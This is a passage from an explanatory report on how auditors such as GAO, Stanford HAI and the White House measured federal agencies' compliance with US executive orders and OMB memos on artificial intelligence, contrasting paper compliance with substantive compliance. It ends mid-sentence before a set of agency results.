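# Checklist and substantive compliance in audits of US executive orders on AI

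## The directives, their auditors and what counts as compliance

Since 2019, US presidents have issued executive orders telling federal agencies how to use, buy and keep track of artificial intelligence. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it, but it is weaker than a statute because a later president can cancel it without Congress. Agencies report what they have done, mostly to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal spending and management. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the inspectors general, who work inside the agencies, have audited some of those reports.

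An agency can comply with such an order in two senses. Checklist compliance means that the required item exists, such as a document, a meeting or a completed field on a form. Substantive compliance means that the action the requirement is meant to produce takes place and that someone can show it in the systems concerned. An agency that publishes a list of its AI systems has complied in the checklist sense even if the list omits half of them. How often checklist compliance occurs without substantive compliance matters outside government too, since the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to assess and limit severe risks, and they mostly report on themselves.

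### From orders to duties

Presidents write these orders in broad terms, and OMB uses memoranda to agency heads to turn them into duties with deadlines. OMB numbers its memoranda in sequence within each fiscal year, so M-25-21 is the twenty-first of fiscal year 2025. Congress has also written some of the same duties into statutes.

| Executive order | Signed | Main demand | OMB memoranda |
|---|---|---|---|
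| EO 13859 | February 2019 | Plan how to regulate AI in industry | M-21-06 |
| EO 13960 | December 2020 | List the government's own AI and bring it into line with common principles | Yearly inventory instructions |
| EO 14110 | October 2023; rescinded January 2025 | Manage AI risks across the government | M-24-10, M-24-18 |
| EO 14179 | January 2025 | Review and replace policies made under EO 14110 | M-25-21, M-25-22 |
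| EO 14319 | July 2025 | Buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles" | M-26-04 |

President Trump signed EO 13859 mainly to promote AI research, but he also told agencies with regulatory powers to send plans for regulating AI to OMB. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of the early orders, OMB used M-21-06 to ask each such agency for the statutes that give it authority over AI, the regulatory barriers that outsiders had pointed out, and any rules it was considering.

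Trump turned to agencies' own use of AI in EO 13960. Each agency had to list its current and planned uses, apart from classified, sensitive and research uses, share the list with other agencies, publish it, and name a responsible official. Agencies also had the harder duty of reviewing the AI already in operation against the order, writing plans to fix or retire whatever fell short, and carrying out those plans. Unlike most of the other early duties, which ended with a document, this one required changes to working systems.

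Within weeks, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which requires OMB to advise agencies on acquiring and using AI and to update the advice every two years for a decade. Each agency must then post either a plan to follow the advice or a written statement that it neither uses AI nor expects to. In December 2022, the Advancing American AI Act made the inventory a statutory duty as well. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) therefore cites that act, EO 13960 and M-25-21 as authorities for the inventory. The statutory duty would remain even if a president revoked EO 13960.

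President Biden's EO 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) had eight guiding principles. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts over 100 requirements in it. OMB put much of the order into practice at agencies through *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo known as M-24-10. Every agency had 60 days to designate a Chief AI Officer, a senior official answerable for its AI, and the largest agencies also had to convene a governance board. OMB set minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and issued a separate memo on purchasing AI, M-24-18, in September 2024.

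Trump rescinded EO 14110 in January 2025 through EO 14148 and signed EO 14179 within days. EO 14179 required White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the rescinded order (Federal Register, 2025). The repeal ended duties that agencies had not finished, which complicates any later count. However, OMB kept the Chief AI Officers, compliance plans, yearly inventory and a set of mandatory safeguards in M-25-21, and it replaced the purchasing memo with M-25-22. By July 2025, GAO had counted 94 current government-wide requirements.

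Under EO 14319, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, must be truthful and ideologically neutral if agencies are to buy them. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to write these principles into their purchasing policies. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a "card" summarizing the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a channel for complaints about biased output. An agency that wants more can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Either way, most of the evidence is self-attestation, a party's own statement that it has met its obligations.

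Judging by their published descriptions, the directives of 2026 add to this list without replacing anything on it. On June 2, Trump signed an order that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents mainly as a cyber defense measure. The order also creates a framework for vetting the most advanced models before release, but Fortune (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a memo Trump sent those agencies the same month, urging faster adoption. M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, set October 19 as the start date for its own AI contract rules, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles,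 2026).

Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that an order of September 29 made "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term in official documents. The orders and memos that auditors have examined all use the older term.

### High-impact AI and the minimum practices

The heaviest duties in M-25-21 fall on "high-impact" AI. Under the definition in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

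- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

Having a person in the loop does not exempt a system from the high-impact category. OMB also presumes fifteen kinds of use to be high-impact, including assessing patient risk, identifying criminal suspects and screening applicants for federal jobs. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) discusses REACH VET, which seems to fit the presumption. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses it to find veterans at elevated risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them.

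The agency itself decides whether a use meets the definition. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside it must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. Interpretations can differ widely. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants likely falls outside a category that calls for extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That category is evidently the one discussed here.

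For high-impact AI an agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment. An agency without access to the code can query the system and observe its outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment, covering the system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs. A reviewer from the agency who took no part in the development must examine it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
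3. Monitor the system in use for declining performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Invite feedback from users and the public, and use it.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they had implemented these practices, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Chief AI Officers can waive a practice for a particular system, and limited pilot projects are exempt. Most of the practices come from M-24-10. Langevin compared the two memos and found that the newer one merges the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories, drops the right to opt out and lets each agency decide how often to monitor.

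### Who audits, and how GAO grades

GAO belongs to the legislative branch, and its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single fifteen-year term. Its auditors can compare many agencies against the same rule, but they cannot order an agency to do anything. Inspectors general, whose offices date mostly from the Inspector General Act of 1978, each cover one agency and can examine it in more depth than GAO can. They report both to the agency's head and to Congress. Their independence is limited because the president appoints those at the larger agencies and can remove them, as Trump did with about seventeen in January 2025. OMB also reviews what agencies send it, but it wrote the rules and answers to the president, so its review is supervision rather than an outside audit.

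For its 2023 report, GAO picked 18 requirements from two executive orders, one statute and M-21-06, and compared the agencies' plans and documents with the wording of each. It rated a requirement fully implemented if the agency gave evidence of satisfying all of it, partially implemented if the evidence covered some of the criteria, and not implemented if the evidence covered none.

Agencies must produce the evidence for their grades on this scale, so "not implemented" covers both an agency that did nothing and one that did something but could not show it. The grade also depends on how the requirement is worded. If a requirement calls only for a plan, an adequate plan receives the top grade whether or not anyone acts on it. The same plan should receive partial credit at best if the agency is also required to carry it out, as in one part of EO 13960. "Fully implemented" can therefore mean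 checklist compliance for one requirement and substantive compliance for another.

When GAO finds a shortfall it usually makes a recommendation to the head of the agency. The agency sees a draft and may agree or object. GAO then publishes the recommendation as open, and federal law gives the agency 180 days to tell Congress what it has done. From there GAO follows up and posts the status on its website, where the GAO page for the 2023 report lists 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. A recommendation can be:

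- open, while the agency has not yet acted;
- open and partially addressed, when the agency has done some of what GAO asked;
- closed as implemented, when GAO accepts that the agency has met the recommendation's intent;
- closed as not implemented, when the agency has not met the intent and time or events have overtaken the recommendation.

A grade describes one moment, while a recommendation's status can change for years afterward. The test for closing a recommendation is also a little looser in form, since GAO can accept a different action that meets the recommendation's intent. That intent still sets the standard, so if GAO recommended that an agency write a plan for updating its inventory, a written plan is enough to close the recommendation.

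GAO's reports also include a standard statement that its auditors must obtain "sufficient, appropriate evidence to provide a reasonable basis" for their findings. The phrase comes from the government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, which GAO publishes and inspectors general also follow. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person. Appropriateness refers to the quality of the evidence, which must be relevant, valid and reliable. Evidence is relevant if it bears logically on the question, valid if it gives a sound basis for measuring what is being assessed, and reliable if others can verify it and would get the same result. The standards rank evidence that auditors directly observe or compute above evidence they learn secondhand.

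Whether evidence is sufficient and appropriate depends on the audit's question. A copy of a plan is sufficient, appropriate evidence that the plan exists, but very poor evidence that anyone follows it. GAO made this kind of distinction in 2023, when it judged the agencies' inventory data reliable enough to describe the inventories and discussed the accuracy of the entries separately. Readers who see the standard sentence can trust that the evidence supports the finding, but they still have to check what the finding was about.

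### Five levels of evidence

GAO's grades show how much of a requirement an agency has met but not how strong the proof is. A separate scale helps to rate the proof at five levels, from weakest to strongest: a statement, a document, an accurate record, an operating safeguard and a measured effect. Proof that an agency has met its duty to inventory AI uses can fall at any of these levels.

The lowest level of compliance is an official's statement to OMB that the agency has listed its uses of AI, or that it has none. OMB's 2025 instructions let agencies report twenty common uses, such as summarizing long reports or sorting email, just by certifying on a form that they exist. Such a statement takes little effort to make, and an outsider can rarely contradict it.

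For 2025, agencies had to send their AI inventory to OMB by December 22 and post a public version by January 28, 2026, as a spreadsheet with prescribed columns. Anyone can check that the file has been posted and look for blank cells, and an auditor who does only that has established checklist compliance.

An accurate record is an inventory that matches the AI the agency actually uses. An auditor cannot confirm this from the inventory alone, because an omitted system leaves no blank cell. The auditor needs a second source, such as purchase records, staff interviews or the agency's authorizations to operate, which are officials' formal decisions that an IT system is secure enough to run. This checking is a lot of work, since the 2025 inventories held 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

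The next question is whether the safeguards operate. An inventory is supposed to help an agency manage its AI, so marking a system as high-impact should lead someone to test it, monitor it and switch it off when it fails. OMB's spreadsheet has columns on these points, including whether the agency tested the system before deployment and whether it has a fail-safe, but most of the answers are multiple choice. A "yes" under testing records only the agency's claim that it tested the system, even if the rest of the row is accurate. To verify such answers, the auditor needs the test results, the monitoring logs, or a demonstration that the fail-safe works.

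A measured effect is a difference in real-world outcomes, such as fewer people wrongly refused a benefit or faulty systems caught sooner. Showing one requires a comparison with the period before the rule or with similar offices the rule doesn't cover, and some reason to think the rule caused the difference.

The level at which compliance becomes substantive rather than checklist varies by requirement. The purpose of an inventory is to show the agency and the public what AI is in use, so an accurate record is already substantive compliance. Substantive compliance with a duty to test or monitor requires an operating safeguard. A measured effect is outside the scope of compliance, because an agency can do everything a rule asks and the rule can still be useless. An agency can also reach a higher level without meeting the lower ones. Engineers may test a system thoroughly without documenting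 it, and an auditor who works from documents will then mark down an agency whose practice is sound.

### Why organizations comply on paper

Sociologists studied the gap between formal rules and daily work long before governments wrote rules about AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan observed that organizations need approval from outsiders, such as funders and legislatures, who expect to see certain offices, plans and procedures. These structures often fit badly with the work or with one another, so organizations keep them for show and let staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They added that such organizations avoid close inspection, because it would expose the gap, and rely on a shared assumption that everyone is acting in good faith.

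Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not apply it. In means-ends decoupling, it applies the policy faithfully, but the policy does little for its stated goal. On the five-level scale, a policy that is not applied gets only as far as the document, while one that is applied but misses its aim can reach the operating safeguard and fail only at the measured effect. Bromley and Powell thought that pressure for accountability pushes organizations from the first kind toward the second, because closer monitoring makes a policy harder to ignore and people then put real effort into routines whose value nobody has established. If they are right, stricter audits of AI rules would produce more testing and paperwork without necessarily making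 systems safer.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), written mainly about Britain, Michael Power argued that auditors of large organizations tend to examine the systems of control because they cannot examine the work itself. Organizations respond by producing files and sign-offs that an auditor can inspect. The audit then provides reassurance, but it can become a ritual that both sides perform competently while nobody examines the underlying work. An audit that checks whether each agency has posted its AI plan is open to this criticism, much more so than one that compares the inventory with purchase records.

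The theory is easy to overuse, because an agency may also leave a safeguard on paper for lack of money or trained staff, or because OMB's instructions came late. Langevin stresses capacity, noting that some Chief AI Officers have dedicated staff and technical expertise, while others hold the title alongside an unrelated job and have little support. A small agency might have nobody else to appoint, even where Meyer and Rowan might see an office created for display. Rules that exist only on paper can also be enforced later. Tim Hallett, in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), described an urban elementary school where a new principal caused turmoil by enforcing accountability rules that teachers had long been free to ignore. An auditor who finds an untested system has shown that practice falls short of policy. To call the policy ceremonial, the auditor would also need to know what resources the agency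 had and what its managers did once they learned of the gap.

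## Choosing which requirements to count

Before reporting a completion rate, auditors have to decide which requirements to count. For orders on AI, this choice can determine the result, because some requirements call for a meeting and others for a change in how a working system treats people. Auditors who count mostly meetings and memos will tend to find high compliance, even if they work carefully.

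The clearest example of an audit choosing which requirements to count is GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), which graded 13 requirements from President Biden's EO 14110. GAO found that agencies had fully implemented all 13, and it made no recommendations.

### How GAO arrived at 13

GAO picked requirements that were due within 150 days of Biden's signature (by the end of March 2024), affected AI management and staffing across the government, and had a clear deliverable.

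These conditions are sensible for an audit. GAO began work in January 2024 and could hardly grade tasks due in 2025, and a duty without a deliverable gives auditors little to check. But each condition also tends to favor easier requirements. Deadlines in the order ran from 30 to 540 days, and the short ones probably went to tasks that an office could finish quickly. Because GAO focused on management and staffing, it audited only three parts of the order and graded nothing from the parts on safety, civil rights, consumers or privacy. By requiring a deliverable, GAO also excluded continuing duties that an agency can never finish, such as using its civil rights office to prevent discrimination by AI in benefit programs.

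Nearly all the responsible bodies were central offices: the White House; OMB; the General Services Administration (GSA); the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules; and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. GAO was therefore mostly assessing offices that write rules for other agencies. None of the 13 requirements obliged anyone to test, monitor or switch off an AI system.

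It is hard to say exactly what share of the order GAO covered, because sources count its requirements differently. GAO counts more than 100. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 150, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported nearly 150 actions for 50 federal bodies. The 13 requirements GAO covered are less than 13 percent of the order by GAO's count and about 9 percent by Stanford's.

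The totals differ partly because a paragraph with several subparts can count as one duty or as many. GAO's list of 13 requirements has the same problem. GAO counts OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI as one requirement, although OMB had to include nine specified elements, among them minimum safeguards and a list of uses presumed to be risky. GAO also counts the creation of the White House AI Council as one requirement, although the order itself set up the council ("There is established..."), so the requirement was complete as soon as Biden signed. GAO lists no due date for the council or for the yearly inventory instructions, so those two met the 150-day condition only loosely.

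### What the 13 requirements demanded

The table sorts the requirements by their main verb and uses the five-level scale to classify the evidence in GAO's report. GAO did not assign these levels.

| Verb | Requirement | Main evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convene | Council of agencies' Chief AI Officers | A meeting invitation; OMB's account of the membership | Document |
| Convene | AI and Technology Talent Task Force | Officials' account of the meetings; the group's April 2024 report | Document |
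| Establish | White House AI Council | The order itself; officials' account of the meetings | Document |
| Issue | Guidance on agencies' use of AI | M-24-10, with the nine elements | Document |
| Issue | Yearly inventory instructions | Instructions from early 2023; a draft update from March 2024 | Document |
| Issue | Framework for prioritizing AI in cloud-security reviews | The final framework, dated June 27, 2024 | Document |
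| Issue | Guidance on pay incentives | OPM memo of February 2024 | Document |
| Consider | Priority for AI projects in a technology fund | Officials' account of two meetings | Statement |
| Consider | Hiring outside the usual competitive process | OPM memo allowing it | Document |
| Identify | Priority missions, skills and hiring routes | Officials' account; mission activities that GAO verified | Document |
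| Review | Hiring rules, with direct-hire authority if appropriate | OPM's word for the review; its memo granting the authority | Statement for the review, document for the grant |
| Coordinate | Shared hiring across agencies | A presentation on the process; a public job posting | Document |
| Develop and begin to implement | Plans to recruit AI staff | A working jobs website; reported applications and hires | Document, with statements about results |

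A requirement to "consider" something is the easiest to satisfy. The Technology Modernization Board reviews agencies' proposals for money from a central fund for IT projects. Biden told it to consider giving AI projects priority "as it deems appropriate", so its members could have discussed the idea, rejected it and still complied. GSA officials told GAO that the board "verbally considered" the question at two meetings in November 2023. The board did more than it had to. The fund's managers called for AI proposals in February 2024, and six agencies had sent one by June.

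GAO cites an invitation to a December 2023 meeting as evidence for the council of Chief AI Officers. The invitation is decent evidence that OMB called a meeting, but it shows little about who attended or what they decided. GAO relied on OMB's account of the membership.

The four "issue" requirements are easier to verify, since anyone can read the result, but the strength of the evidence varied a lot. M-24-10 came out on time, and GAO could compare it with the order element by element. The evidence for the inventory instructions was much weaker, because the only finished version dated from early 2023, months before Biden signed the order, and the update was still a draft. GAO accepted this because the duty is annual and OMB expected to finish the new instructions by the end of 2024. A stricter grader could reasonably have rated this requirement as only partially met.

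GSA issued the cloud-security framework five months late. The framework was meant to set which AI products would get priority in FedRAMP, the GSA program that checks whether cloud services are secure enough for federal use. The order gave GSA 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to "develop and issue" it. By then, GSA had only a draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), dated January 26 and marked "DRAFT PRE-DECISIONAL" on its cover. GSA issued the final version on June 27.

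GAO graded the requirements as of June 2024, so it counted the framework as fully implemented even though it was issued late. A rating of "fully implemented" therefore does not show whether an agency met its deadline. The audit report gives both the due month and the date of issue but does not discuss the gap. If GAO had graded the requirements as of the end of May, the score would have been at most 12 of 13. The delay may have improved the framework. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) mentions more than 200 comments on the draft in less than two months.

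Some of the requirements changed what agencies could do. On December 29, 2023, OPM issued a memo giving agencies direct-hire authority for four kinds of AI-related job until the end of 2028. This authority lets an agency appoint a qualified applicant without first rating and ranking all the others. The memo gave agencies a legal power they could use, which was the order's aim, so this is substantive compliance even though the proof is only at the second level. The order also called for an "evidence-based review" of whether agencies needed the authority, and for that GAO cites OPM's own statement that it had done one.

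OPM went further than it had to on another "consider" requirement by allowing temporary appointments outside the competitive process. For the shared hiring effort, ten specialists from nine agencies met to define the skills a data scientist needs, and OPM advertised the job in January 2024. The cloud framework also had a practical result, since companies could start applying for priority review of their AI products the day GSA issued it.

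It is less clear whether all this brought more AI experts into government. OMB, the office in charge, told GAO that agencies had hired over 150 people into AI and related roles since the order, and that the new jobs website had produced about 2,300 applications by February 2024. GAO does not compare these figures with hiring before the order, so they don't show whether the order increased hiring. GAO's own conclusions are cautious, mostly stating that the offices are now "better positioned" to do their work.

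### The case for GAO's approach

GAO can defend the perfect score on two grounds. The first is that it grades agencies on the text of each requirement. If the president tells a board to consider something, an auditor has no basis for marking the board down because it spent no money. Auditors who graded agencies on what they thought the president should have asked for would be making policy, and agencies would be right to object. On this view, the weakness is in how the White House wrote the order.

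The other reason is that coordination has to come first. GAO's online summary describes the 13 completed requirements as "laying the groundwork for government-wide AI efforts." There is good evidence for this, since GAO found in its December 2023 audit that agencies could not write plans to follow OMB's guidance on AI because OMB had not yet issued any. OMB removed that obstacle by issuing M-24-10.

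Both arguments are sound, but they support a narrow reading of the score. It shows that the central offices did most of the work that other agencies needed before they could start their own, but it is weak evidence of what those agencies did next. Their work was harder, and much of it came due after the audit or never came due because President Trump rescinded the order first.

### The White House's count

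The White House kept a much larger count. It published five progress statements on EO 14110 in 2024, and each time it reported that agencies had finished everything due so far:

- the 90-day actions, on January 29, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024);
- the 150-day actions, on March 28, in *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024);
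- the 180-day actions, on April 29, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days Following President Biden's Landmark* (2024);
- the 270-day actions, on July 26, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024);
- every action for the first year, "more than one hundred in all", on October 30, in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).

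An action counted as complete if the agency reported it complete. The January and April statements reported "all" the activities complete, but the accompanying tables covered "many of" them, so a reader could not check every item.

The cloud-security framework shows that the rule could produce a false result. It was a 90-day action, but only a draft existed on January 29. That day, the White House announced that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions, and in April it added that they had completed each one on time. Someone may have counted the draft as the framework, but the claim still contradicts GAO's dates.

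The wording of a requirement also affects what counts as meeting it. The order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule making US cloud companies report when foreign customers train powerful AI models. A proposal was therefore enough, and no company had to report anything until Commerce made the rule final. The April list of completed actions is looser still. It includes drafts that a standards agency had released for comment, meetings that the Energy Department had "prepared" for later months, and a Defense Department pilot that had "made progress". Some of this was ahead of schedule, since the final versions of the drafts were not due until July, but it is odd to list these items as completed.

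Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) quotes an advocacy group's description of agencies "drawing up guidelines, memos, and reports" during the year. That description is fair for much of the list, but the National Science Foundation had also launched a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power and data, and the health department had set up a program to record clinical errors caused by AI.

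### Stanford's count

Stanford HAI tracked the order line by line and separately recorded what the White House claimed, what the responsible agency claimed, and what an outsider could confirm. Under the rules in its *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), a requirement was "implemented" if there was enough public evidence apart from the White House statement. It was "in progress" if the work was partial or unclear in extent, or if it had to continue indefinitely. If the researchers found no conclusive evidence, they marked it "not verifiably implemented".

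At 90 days, the White House claimed completion of 21 requirements that had come due. Stanford HAI confirmed 11 as implemented, found 8 in progress and could not verify 2. The completion rate is 100 percent if the agencies' claims are accepted, 90 percent if progress counts, and 52 percent if only confirmed completion counts. Stanford HAI led with the 90 percent figure in February 2024. Its later summary, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, used the 52 percent figure and added one for 180 days, when Stanford HAI could confirm 49 of 69 claimed requirements, or 71 percent.

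Stanford HAI used only public evidence, and some of the work was never public, so the gap between 52 and 100 percent does not mean that agencies made up half their claims. For example, the White House said that the Labor Department had sent the president a report on helping workers displaced by AI. The Stanford HAI tracker has no independent evidence of that report, but it may well have existed. The Department of Homeland Security also withheld details of its assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, and the researchers accepted that publishing them could be dangerous.

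Other differences came from how Stanford HAI defined completion. Developers of the most powerful models were required to report their safety tests to Commerce. The White House treated this requirement as done, but Stanford HAI marked it in progress because Commerce had to go on collecting and evaluating the reports and had not said which companies had to comply. Stanford HAI and GAO also judged different parts of the hiring drive. In February 2024 Stanford HAI called the drive in progress because nobody outside government knew how many people agencies had hired. GAO later rated the requirement on recruitment plans as fully met, which required agencies only to develop plans and "begin to implement" them.

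A grade on the tracker could also rise simply because better evidence turned up. At first, the researchers had little more than an official's oral testimony that the health department had set up its AI task force. They marked the requirement as implemented after press reports and their own contacts with the department.

Stanford HAI was not always stricter than GAO. The order required the Labor Department to publish best practices for employers that covered, at a minimum, the risk of AI displacing jobs. The department published questions and answers, and Stanford HAI marked the requirement implemented while noting that the document did not mention job displacement. Under GAO's definition, the requirement should have been marked partially implemented at best, because the order made that topic mandatory.

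The White House's figures look too high, and Stanford HAI's strict figures are probably too low. GAO could settle individual cases better than either because it could ask for internal documents and question officials, but it looked at only 13 requirements. Stanford HAI last updated its tracker in June 2024, so it never tested the White House's October claim of more than one hundred completed actions.

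### What "guidance issued" leaves out

Four of GAO's 13 requirements called for an office to issue something. GAO checked that memo M-24-10 contained the nine elements the order named. Checking for those elements is separate from judging whether guidance is good enough for the problem, which GAO did for privacy in *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026).

In January 2025, GAO brought together 12 experts for a three-day online panel on the privacy risks of AI and the difficulty of controlling them. The discussions produced 13 challenges. GAO dropped three that it could not reasonably expect OMB to address in guidance, for instance because they required a change in statute, which only Congress can make. It then compared the other ten with OMB's guidance as of January 2026 and rated each as fully, partially or not addressed.

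OMB fully addressed two of the ten privacy challenges. FedScoop identifies them as the shortage of staff who can use AI while limiting privacy risks and the difficulty of using AI with privacy protections on a large scale. OMB partially addressed the other eight. Collins (2026) reported in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* that OMB had not clearly explained how agencies should audit models that process sensitive information or separate that information from the rest of a model's training data. OMB's guidance also had gaps on performance metrics, consent and privacy impact assessments.

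In M-25-21, the memo that replaced M-24-10, OMB told agencies to revisit their internal privacy policies and update them where necessary by December 29, 2025. But GAO found that OMB had not specified which known privacy risks agencies should consider when writing these policies. An agency could therefore update its policy on time and still overlook a risk that the experts considered well known. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps, either by issuing new guidance or by having agencies share what works through bodies such as the Chief AI Officer Council. OMB did not comment on the draft.

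GAO reviewed newer memos against the experts' list, which OMB had no legal duty to follow, so its score of 2 of 10 does not correct the score of 13 of 13. A different panel might have produced a different list. The score also depends on how one counts partially addressed challenges. With half a point for each, OMB would get 60 percent. The review does show that checking whether guidance was issued reveals little about its content. OMB's AI guidance would pass that check, yet it gave agencies only part of an answer to most of the privacy problems the experts raised.

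### Counting under the current rules

GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) lists the 94 requirements now in force, which it drew from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memos. The list is a starting point for calculating a completion rate, but GAO described the requirements without assessing whether they had been met.

GAO's selection was almost the reverse of the 2024 audit's. It kept only requirements with something still to deliver, which excluded one-time tasks that agencies had already finished and included continuing duties. The requirements for agencies in general include having a Chief AI Officer, publishing an AI strategy by September 30, 2025, preparing a yearly inventory and adhering to standards for the use of AI. An auditor can confirm in a few minutes that an agency has an officer and a published strategy, but checking whether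 it adheres to the standards could take months and would require examining the systems themselves.

A sample from this list could therefore produce almost any compliance rate. The rate would probably be close to 100 percent if an auditor drew mostly appointments and publications, and much lower if the auditor drew mostly continuing duties. It would be more informative to sort the 94 requirements by verb and publish two rates, one for requirements that end with a document or a meeting and one for those that an agency can meet only by changing how it uses AI.

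## Checking that required documents exist and are complete

Once auditors have chosen which requirements to count, they collect the required documents from agencies and compare them with the instructions. For the early AI directives, researchers at Stanford searched for publicly available documents in late 2022, and GAO requested them from agencies in an audit that ran from April 2022 to December 2023. Both reviews covered EO 13859, EO 13960 and the AI in Government Act, so each can be used to check the other.

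### What the public could find

The Stanford team released its results in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (Stanford HAI, 2022) and published a fuller account in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023). The 2023 paper lists all 45 instructions to federal bodies in the three texts. Between late October and mid-November 2022, the team searched for public evidence that each one had been carried out. They read ambiguous instructions in the agencies' favor.

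They confirmed that 27 percent of the requirements had been implemented and found that agencies had failed to meet another 16 percent by the deadline. They could not tell whether the remaining 58 percent had been implemented. The breakdown by law makes sense only if the column headings in the paper's summary table are swapped. With the headings swapped, they confirmed implementation of 39 percent of the requirements in EO 13859, 13 percent in EO 13960 and 17 percent in the act. Agencies had met none of the act's four requirements with deadlines.

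The team also searched for one document in particular, the AI inventory that EO 13960 required. For each agency they tried the prescribed web address, a general web search, the agency's own site and the library at AI.gov. The rate depended on which agencies they counted:

| Agencies, counting bureaus separately from departments | Number | No public inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order seemed to cover | 220 | 168 (76%) |
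| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Those with AI uses that an earlier study had identified | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The last row is the most informative because its 49 agencies had AI to list, according to a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Nearly half of them had posted nothing. Many of the 168 may have had no AI to list, and neither the order nor the instructions specified whether such agencies had to post a statement saying so.

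The objection to Stanford HAI's later tracker, that an agency may have acted without leaving public evidence, applies here too. Its importance depends on the requirement. If an agency has to publish an inventory and nobody can find it after four kinds of search, the agency has failed or come close to failing, even if it has an inventory in its files. If an agency has to consider AI when it plans its research budget, an outsider would not expect to find much evidence whether or not it did so. Lawrence and colleagues accept the objection and therefore classify more than half of the requirements as "unknown".

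GAO's audit helps to test the objection, because GAO could see documents that the public could not. In two cases the public record made agencies look worse, or at least emptier, than they were:

- OPM had until May 2021 to send Congress a plan for creating a job category for AI work. Lawrence and colleagues listed this among the unmet requirements. GAO found that OPM had sent the plan in December 2021, which was late but almost a year before the Stanford search.
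- The National Science Foundation had stated publicly that it had no AI uses to report under the order. It had given OMB a list of six, all for internal use.

The two agree on the larger items, that OMB had not issued its guidance on buying and using AI and that OPM had not created the job category. The public search seems to have been reliable for documents that agencies had to publish, but much less reliable for those they exchanged with each other.

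After the white paper came out, at least eight agencies, including the Education and Treasury departments, posted an inventory or an explanation. Lawrence and colleagues welcomed any part their study had played in this but warned that a metric stops being a reliable indicator once agencies treat it as the goal.

### GAO's grades

GAO examined 23 of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, leaving out the Defense Department, on which it had recently issued separate reports. It chose 18 requirements that had government-wide reach, had a clear deliverable, and concerned AI in operation rather than research or defense. In its result tables, GAO grades 12 requirements for offices with government-wide roles and six for individual agencies, but its text reverses the two numbers.

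The central offices met seven of their 12 requirements in full:

| Office | Met | Partly met | Not met | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | 2 | 0 | 1 | Guidance on buying and using AI, due in September 2021 |
| OPM | 1 | 1 | 2 | The job category and staffing forecasts; a list of programs that lend staff between offices; a report on using them to spread AI skills |
| GSA | 2 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
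| Commerce Department | 2 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| OSTP | 0 | 1 | 0 | Telling agencies which of them had duties under EO 13859 |

Several of these offices were also responsible for the 13 requirements of EO 14110 that GAO would grade as fully implemented in 2024.

Of the 23 individual agencies, ten met every requirement that applied to them, 12 met some, and one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was exempt. The results for the other 22 varied widely by requirement:

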